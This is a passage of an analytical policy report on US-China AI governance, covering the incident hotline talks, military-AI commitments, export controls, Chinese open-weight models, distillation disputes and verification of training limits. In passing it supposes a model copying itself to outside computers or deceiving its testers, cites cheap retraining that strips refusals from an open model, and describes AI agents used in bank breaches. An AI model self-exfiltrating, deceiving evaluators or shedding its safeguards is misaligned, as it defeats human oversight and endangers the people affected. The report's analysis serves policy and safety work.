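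In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda for filling these gaps. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations says in the commentary that the two sides had very little time in September, so they left specific questions for November. The commentary suggests they start by agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

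That last suggestion is surprisingly demanding, because a government that kept quiet would face consequences. The account often reflects official thinking, but its article is not a negotiating position.

### The missing November round

On 10 November, Bessent described in a New York speech what the United States wanted from the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month to advance the dialogue. A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

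Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulating AI could hold back innovation, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The official Chinese account makes the contrast look milder. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and that Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. A government can reject regulation at home and still want a warning when a foreign model causes trouble. But an exchange on testing models before release would be of limited use if one government then declined to require any tests.

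There seems to be no public report that the planned November round took place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. On 24 November, the Chinese news organisation Caixin published a column by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a caption that still described the next dialogue as due that month. Officials may have met privately or counted the leaders' conversation as the round. Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident or a procedure for reporting one.

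Bessent reported the only new result. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would cover much more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But both governments publicly reported that understanding, while the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention military AI.

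Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The word "involved" could mean that a person approves each target, or only that a commander approves an operation in which software chooses the targets. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders had another chance to settle this at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

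### How state ties help

The Chinese government can make its companies keep an international promise, at least when officials can observe whether they comply. If Beijing agreed with Washington that developers should test whether their models can help with biological weapons, it could add that test to the existing filing system.

Chinese experts' official connections are also useful. If a foreign scientist convinces Xue Lan of a danger, he can raise it with the State Council. Western scientists can testify in parliaments and write newspaper articles, but few have a regular advisory role at the top of government. Bengio and Russell have signed the same warnings as Yao but have not persuaded Washington to adopt them.

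State control helps the incident channel mainly by making companies report to officials. Suppose a Chinese developer's model copies itself to outside computers. The company must notice and tell officials, the officials must judge the incident serious enough to report, and somebody senior must agree to tell Washington. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, although a model that deceives its testers inside a laboratory might not count as one.

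### Why partners don't always trust the answers

State ties probably make the other steps harder. An official who tells other countries about an accident may embarrass leaders who have praised the company responsible, and the company may worry about getting its next approval. Both therefore have reasons to wait until they are more certain, even though an early warning is much more useful than a late one.

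An AI hotline would work only if Chinese leaders were willing to answer it, and China's military hotlines are a discouraging precedent. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister, who declined the call. Chinese leaders have also suspended military and arms control talks to protest against American dealings with Taiwan. They might treat an AI channel differently, since an escaped model could threaten both countries.

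Candour is also a problem in expert talks. A Chinese scholar who advises the government can discuss loss of control, which Xi has mentioned, but would take a risk by telling foreigners that a leading Chinese company had poor safeguards. Travel restrictions on AI staff make it harder for the engineers who know most about such weaknesses to attend. Foreigners may therefore hear an honest account of general risks but learn very little about particular models.

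Foreign partners also doubt that Chinese institutions are independent. Because CnAISDA's members have ties to the state, outsiders can't easily tell how freely they tested a model they call safe. State ownership alone doesn't explain the distrust, since British and American testing bodies are also government bodies. But those bodies have published unfavourable results about models from their own countries' companies and allies. CnAISDA would do more for its reputation by publishing a few critical reports on leading Chinese models, with enough detail for foreigners to repeat the tests, than by formally declaring its independence.

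Third countries can help by hosting talks. In April 2025, Singapore brought Chinese and Western researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research, including how to test models and keep them under control. A neutral host can't remove the pressures on participants, but it lets Chinese and American scientists meet without traveling to each other's countries.

### What sanctions do to scientific contact

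American scientists may still meet staff of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a CnAISDA member on the US Entity List. Under the listing, anyone who sends goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules to BAAI needs a licence.

The rules don't cover published research, so an American can discuss a public paper with BAAI or use its open models. But they might need a licence to send BAAI unpublished test software or explain an unpublished method in detail. The penalties for a mistake can be severe, so a university lawyer may well advise a researcher to avoid the conversation entirely.

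Export controls are a particular obstacle to work on dangerous capabilities. Researchers often keep their hardest tests secret, because a list of good questions about making a virus could help someone make one, and because developers could train their models on published questions. Secret tests are more likely to fall under export controls, so the two countries can share general principles more easily than the tools needed to apply them.

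The US government has already made an exception for technical standards. American companies realised they might be breaking the rules by discussing standards in meetings attended by Huawei, which is also on the Entity List. The Commerce Department responded by allowing them to share certain technology for that purpose. It could make a similar exception for safety testing, limited to methods that don't help anyone build a stronger model.

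Zhipu is on the list, yet foreign testers have good reason to exchange findings with it because its models are among the most capable from the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The US government also accuses Zhipu of helping the Chinese military. Congress would strongly resist an exception broad enough to include the company, but a narrower one would leave out an important developer.

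Chinese export controls could be a barrier too, alongside American controls. China's draft export catalogue from October 2026 would require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Such AI is useful for testing how well a model can hack. The commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for joint research abroad. If it keeps that promise, Chinese safety researchers would face less delay from their own government than from the American government.

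The United States and China also renewed their general agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, but only for basic research. The United States insisted on excluding critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Scientists who want to work together on AI safety therefore lack the official backing that earlier generations had in fields such as public health.

### Obstacles on the American side

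Trump agreed to the incident channel but resisted most other limits on AI. In September he argued that slowing development would help China catch up, and said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This makes it hard for American negotiators to ask China for demanding commitments. If they proposed mandatory safety tests, their Chinese counterparts could ask whether American companies would have to pass them too.

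Washington has also become less willing to work through international bodies. In 2024 the United States and China each supported the other's resolution on AI at the UN. Since Trump returned to office, the American government has rejected governance of AI by international bodies and voted against the appointment of the UN's scientific panel. Supporting the UN suits China, because most member countries are friendlier to its position than the Western summits were. But the United States can't influence how the panel develops if it opposes the panel altogether.

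American chip policy gives China another reason for suspicion. The new rule against renting computing power abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. A week earlier, a China Daily editorial had called it contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. Chinese officials have an obvious interest in making this argument, but they may reasonably wonder whether sharing information about a dangerous Chinese model would lead to help or to another sanction.

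A government can want both safety and a lead over its rival. Bessent said openly that competition would continue, and the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated over nuclear weapons while restricting trade. These goals conflict more in AI because the same chips, researchers and test results can improve a model's abilities as well as its safety.

The American government also has trouble speaking for its own companies. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. That office isn't part of the channel to Beijing, and 15 days would be very slow for an international warning. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could build trust with China first while the federal government moved more slowly. A state can share its experience, but it can't conduct foreign policy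 or lift export controls.

The talks are also hard to sustain. The 2024 Geneva dialogue did not continue under the next US president, and the 2026 version relies heavily on Trump's personal relationship with Xi. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Chinese negotiators have to consider what happens after Trump's term ends in January 2029. American negotiators face less uncertainty about who will lead China, but they can't be sure that Xi's priorities will stay the same.

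Suspicion of personal contact with China may also discourage Americans from taking part in talks. Ng notes that the Shenzhen meeting came soon after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Such a case is likely to make executives more careful about private conversations with Chinese counterparts, including those about safety.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. For example, each side could describe how it tests whether a model can detect that it is under evaluation, without sharing the test itself. Abiri's column proposes a more ambitious next stage, in which the two sides would discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China could impose such duties faster, but has so far written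 most of them as guidance. The United States has more experience with the tests, but its president doesn't want to make them compulsory.

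## What does state alignment mean for other countries' policy on frontier models?

Talks with Beijing have produced few binding commitments, and companies in other countries already run Chinese models, often from downloaded weights. Governments in those countries have to decide whether to restrict the models, and whether slowing their own developers would let China take the lead. Both decisions depend partly on how firmly they think Beijing controls its AI companies.

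### The House committees' investigation

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a 50-page report on 20 November. The committees examined where the models came from, how Chinese companies had trained them, and whether American developers offered a good alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the evidence includes company documents, classified briefings and closed-door meetings with agencies, businesses and academics.

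The chairmen used three companies as examples. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies told them:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.
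- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the model underneath.

Large businesses clearly use Chinese models for real work, but three chosen examples can't show how common this is. DoorDash's threshold is also low, since 25 families at $5,000 each would cost only $125,000. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, relays the chairmen's broader figure that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model website over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model many times and another may download it once and run it for millions of customers.

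The chairmen convincingly attribute the models' popularity to their being cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. In the ranking they consulted, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Their claim that open release is a deliberate state strategy to make foreigners dependent is less convincing, because DeepSeek and others began publishing weights before the government endorsed the practice, although the state now supports it.

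*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations from the chairmen. They want an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to have the government test Chinese models systematically.

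The Trump administration has already taken a smaller step. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Officials have also discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) explains that disclosure would discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

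### A second Huawei?

The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models could be a worse problem, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, where it is harder to find than a radio on a tower.

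They are right about tracing, as the Anysphere case shows. But replacing a model is often easier than replacing a phone network. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately. This is a better reason to keep an inventory of models than to fear another $5 billion bill.

The comparison also combines several risks that call for different policies. Sending data to China is a serious concern with DeepSeek's own app, but the committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces it. Beijing could cut off future versions, though customers could keep using the version they have. Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This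 may be an accidental effect of political training, but customers get less secure code whether or not anyone intended it.

CNAS (2026), a report from an American think tank, separates deliberate use of AI systems by the Communist Party from the spread of Chinese models through open release and low prices. That spread creates risks even if Beijing does nothing. Better evidence about party control would therefore help a government judge the danger of sabotage, but would make little difference to its policy on criminals who download models.

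Chinese state-linked media dispute the motive for the investigation. When the committees wrote to DoorDash in the summer, Chinese industry experts told the party-owned *Global Times* that the request was politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). Their point about cost is consistent with the committees' findings. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Smalley that the problem is that companies ignore security to save money.

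A ban modelled on the American proposals would hurt developers in poorer countries more than it would hurt Airbnb, which can afford the alternatives. In China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), Evan Freidin argues that open weights let developers in South-East Asia, Africa and Latin America adapt models to their own languages at low cost, but concedes that people may misuse the models.

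### The distillation dispute

American officials also object to how Chinese companies built their models. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they call it the core of the companies' development strategy. The table combines their account with Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*:

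| Company | Main American models allegedly used | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | From late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Late 2025 |
| StepFun, a Shanghai start-up | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Zhipu | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. The agencies describe a grey market in which intermediaries called "transfer stations" hide where requests come from, and teams of developers share premium subscriptions.

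AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen. An answer that is expensive to generate can be reused to help train many later models.

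At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitment. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) interpret an American government memo on distillation as an effort to keep access to AI aligned with American interests. That interpretation may well be right, but it doesn't address the allegation that companies used fake accounts.

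The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation in general but doesn't tell companies to distil American models. This fits a state that sets a goal and lets companies choose their methods.

Part of the advisory's list also can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

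### How much does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Specialists disagree too. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models, especially for step-by-step reasoning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) says distillation gives reasoning a useful head start but is not the main cause of progress.

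In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, so DeepSeek's share was tiny. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on its V4 model.

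If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That percentage alone is misleading because developers teach reasoning and tool use late in training, with far less data. At that stage, a few thousand excellent solutions can matter more than billions of words from the web.

The evidence supports the claim that several companies distilled American models on a large scale, saving time and money. It doesn't establish that they couldn't make progress without distillation. The agencies advise American developers to detect suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. If these measures work and Chinese progress slows sharply, the "core" claim will look stronger, although the new limits on renting chips could also cause such a slowdown.

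### Why nobody can recall released weights

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can correct a fault, block a user or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, every download is a complete copy that works without the company. Users can also retrain their copies. Bot Mutiny reports that retraining Zhipu's newest open-weight model cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

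Any rule that relies on the developer's cooperation therefore has to take effect before release. Afterwards, governments have to rely on other people:

| Measure | Who has to act | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | The developer or its government | None |
| Order to withdraw the model | The developer | None, though new downloads become harder |
| Ban or disclosure rule | Companies that use the model | Law-abiding companies comply |
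| Checks on cloud customers | Cloud providers | Can stop users who rent computers |
| Repairs to vulnerable software | The software's owners | None, but attacks are less likely to work |

Most of the House recommendations concern American users, whom Congress can regulate, and would do little to stop foreign criminals. An American open-weight programme might reduce dependence on China, but anyone could copy and retrain its models too.

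The chairmen also warn that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Zhipu's newest model roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic judged that model too dangerous for general release. The lead is therefore still close to six months, and a restricted American model can help defenders find and fix software flaws before a similar model is available to everyone.

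### What happened at the South Korean banks

The chairmen call a series of breaches at South Korean banks an early warning. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported on 6 October that the breaches had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. A week later, the financial regulator's count had risen to 16 firms and about 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

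News reports support the chairmen's claim that the attacker used Chinese AI, but the attacker also used American products. The American security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool that searches for network weaknesses and tries to exploit them. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) adds that the attacker combined ARTEX with models from DeepSeek and Zhipu and with Grok 4.6, an American model, in separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code.

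CrowdStrike thought the attacker spoke Chinese and was possibly after money. Nobody has publicly tied the attacks to the Chinese state. They fit CNAS's second kind of risk, in which powerful tools spread without a government directing their use. A ban on Chinese models in South Korean offices would not have stopped this attacker, but better security might have, since regulators found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed.

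Anthropic could close a Claude account, but the Chinese models' developers could not have cut off the attacker's access if the attacker ran downloaded copies. The attacker still apparently used Claude Code, so the ability to block users helps only if the developer notices the misuse in time.

### Would a slowdown in the West let China catch up?

Opponents of limits on American developers often argue that China would use a slowdown to catch up. Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, so Chinese companies would draw level if American progress stopped for that long while their own continued at its usual pace.

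That calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, an American slowdown would deprive Chinese companies of better models to copy. They could approach the best existing American model, but passing it would be much harder. People who consider Chinese companies mainly copyists therefore have less reason to worry about being overtaken during a pause. The danger is greater if Chinese engineers are as capable as *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* suggests.

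Computing power also matters. In an earlier report, the House Select Committee on China blamed China's lagging models partly on its weakness in making chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese companies could still catch up during a long pause, because it usually costs less to match a level of capability than to reach it first. Staying ahead afterwards would be harder with so few chips.

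The type of slowdown also matters. If American companies delayed releases but kept training, Chinese companies would lose access to new models while the real American lead grew. A halt to training would give China a better chance to catch up. Safety tests lasting a few weeks would use up only part of a seven-month lead.

Some advocates of the catch-up argument also assume that Beijing is racing to build AGI. Kyle Chan told a congressional hearing in April that Chinese policymakers want useful AI rather than AGI (Chan 2026). At the same hearing, Yusuf Mahmood described the successes of Chinese companies as increasingly part of a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. The catch-up argument doesn't depend on either claim about Beijing. DeepSeek's founder wants to build general intelligence for his own reasons, so his company can pursue it as long as the government doesn't interfere.

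### Could Beijing enforce an agreed limit?

The Chinese state's power over companies worries opponents of an international agreement, but supporters can cite the same power in favor of one. Beijing decides who may import Nvidia's H200 chips, requires companies to register public chatbots with the government, and can stop founders from leaving the country. It forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus and destroyed much of the private tutoring industry. If Chinese leaders agreed to limit frontier training, they could probably make Alibaba or DeepSeek comply without waiting for a new law or being blocked by a court.

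But this argument assumes that leaders would want to enforce the limit even when doing so required large sacrifices. So far they have left severe-risk testing voluntary, although they could have required it. Local governments might also protect a company that brought them jobs and tax revenue.

The Chinese state has the most leverage over large, well-known companies when they launch a model publicly. That leverage would be less useful against a team quietly training a model on smuggled chips, and useless if the government itself ran the secret project. The Ministry of State Security has supported evading American chip controls, so outsiders have reason to fear that officials would help hide a violation. Beijing can more easily restrain a company under firm state control, but that company's employees are also less likely to tell foreigners that it is cheating.

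Foreign governments considering an agreement with Beijing need to know whether it intends to comply, and whether others would notice if it didn't. Nye and Sun's question about companies, whether managers obey because they fear punishment or because they share the state's aims, matters much less for this purpose.

### How outsiders could check

Limits on training are hard to verify because nobody outside China knows exactly how many chips it has or where they are. ChinaTechNews cites an estimate that the smuggled chips alone may be equivalent to 660,000 H100s. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, about 32,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, in 90 days.

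That is only about 5 percent of the smuggled chips, so inspectors could find the other 95 percent and still miss enough for one such run. But the chips would have to be connected in large clusters and would need roughly 50 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. Satellite images, power records and chip purchases could lead to suspicious buildings, but inspectors would need to go inside to learn what the chips were being used for.

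Access to Chinese technology companies is already poor. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reports that Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of American congressional advisers in July. The refusal suggests that routine inspections would be difficult, although declining a meeting is much less serious than breaking a treaty, and the visitors worked for a legislature that wants to restrict these companies. American companies might be just as reluctant to show Chinese inspectors their data centres.

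A rule about releases would be much easier to check. If both governments promised that developers would not publish weights for models above an agreed level of hacking ability, foreign testers could download each new model and measure it. Developers can't hide a published model's abilities for long. The tests would come too late to recall a dangerous model, but they would show whether the promise had been kept and whether to trust the next one. Testers could not check models that companies keep for internal use.

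### How other governments influence their companies

The United States also has considerable power over its AI companies. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. The House chairmen have a similar worry about Chinese developers, whose training choices still affect a model after they sell or release it.

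American officials can apply pressure informally as well. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after removing him. The board acknowledged hearing from senior American officials first, and Trump told CNBC he had strongly favoured Huang's return, according to ChinaTechNews. No law required the board to listen, but Nvidia needs export licences from the same government. This resembles the dependence and anticipation found in China.

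State pressure on companies differs between the US and China partly in how companies can respond and how much outsiders learn. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court, with partial success. Nvidia's board publicly acknowledged the government's input. A Chinese company in either position would have fewer ways to resist, and foreign governments would probably learn less about what happened.

State ownership could bring the American and Chinese systems closer. The Trump administration has reportedly discussed buying stakes in OpenAI and other labs before they go public. In The Wire China, Angela Huyue Zhang describes support from both Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders for a public fund that would share AI's profits with citizens. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ideas. China's national AI fund has a different purpose, but owning stakes in AI labs would give Washington the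 same conflict of interest over safety that Beijing already has.

Zhang also warns that state stakes could make AI companies "too big to fail". OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused controversy in 2025 by suggesting that a federal backstop could help pay for computing infrastructure. If a government guaranteed a developer's debts, a long safety delay could cost taxpayers as well as shareholders money.

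Most countries have no frontier developer to own or restrain. The European Union has tried to compensate by setting conditions on access to its market, through an AI Act that covers foreign companies offering general-purpose models there. A fine may persuade Alibaba, which has business to lose in Europe, but it gives regulators little power over a small laboratory that publishes weights and sells nothing in the EU. A country such as South Korea can protect itself most quickly through measures it controls. Its financial authorities are considering loosening the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use AI to defend themselves.
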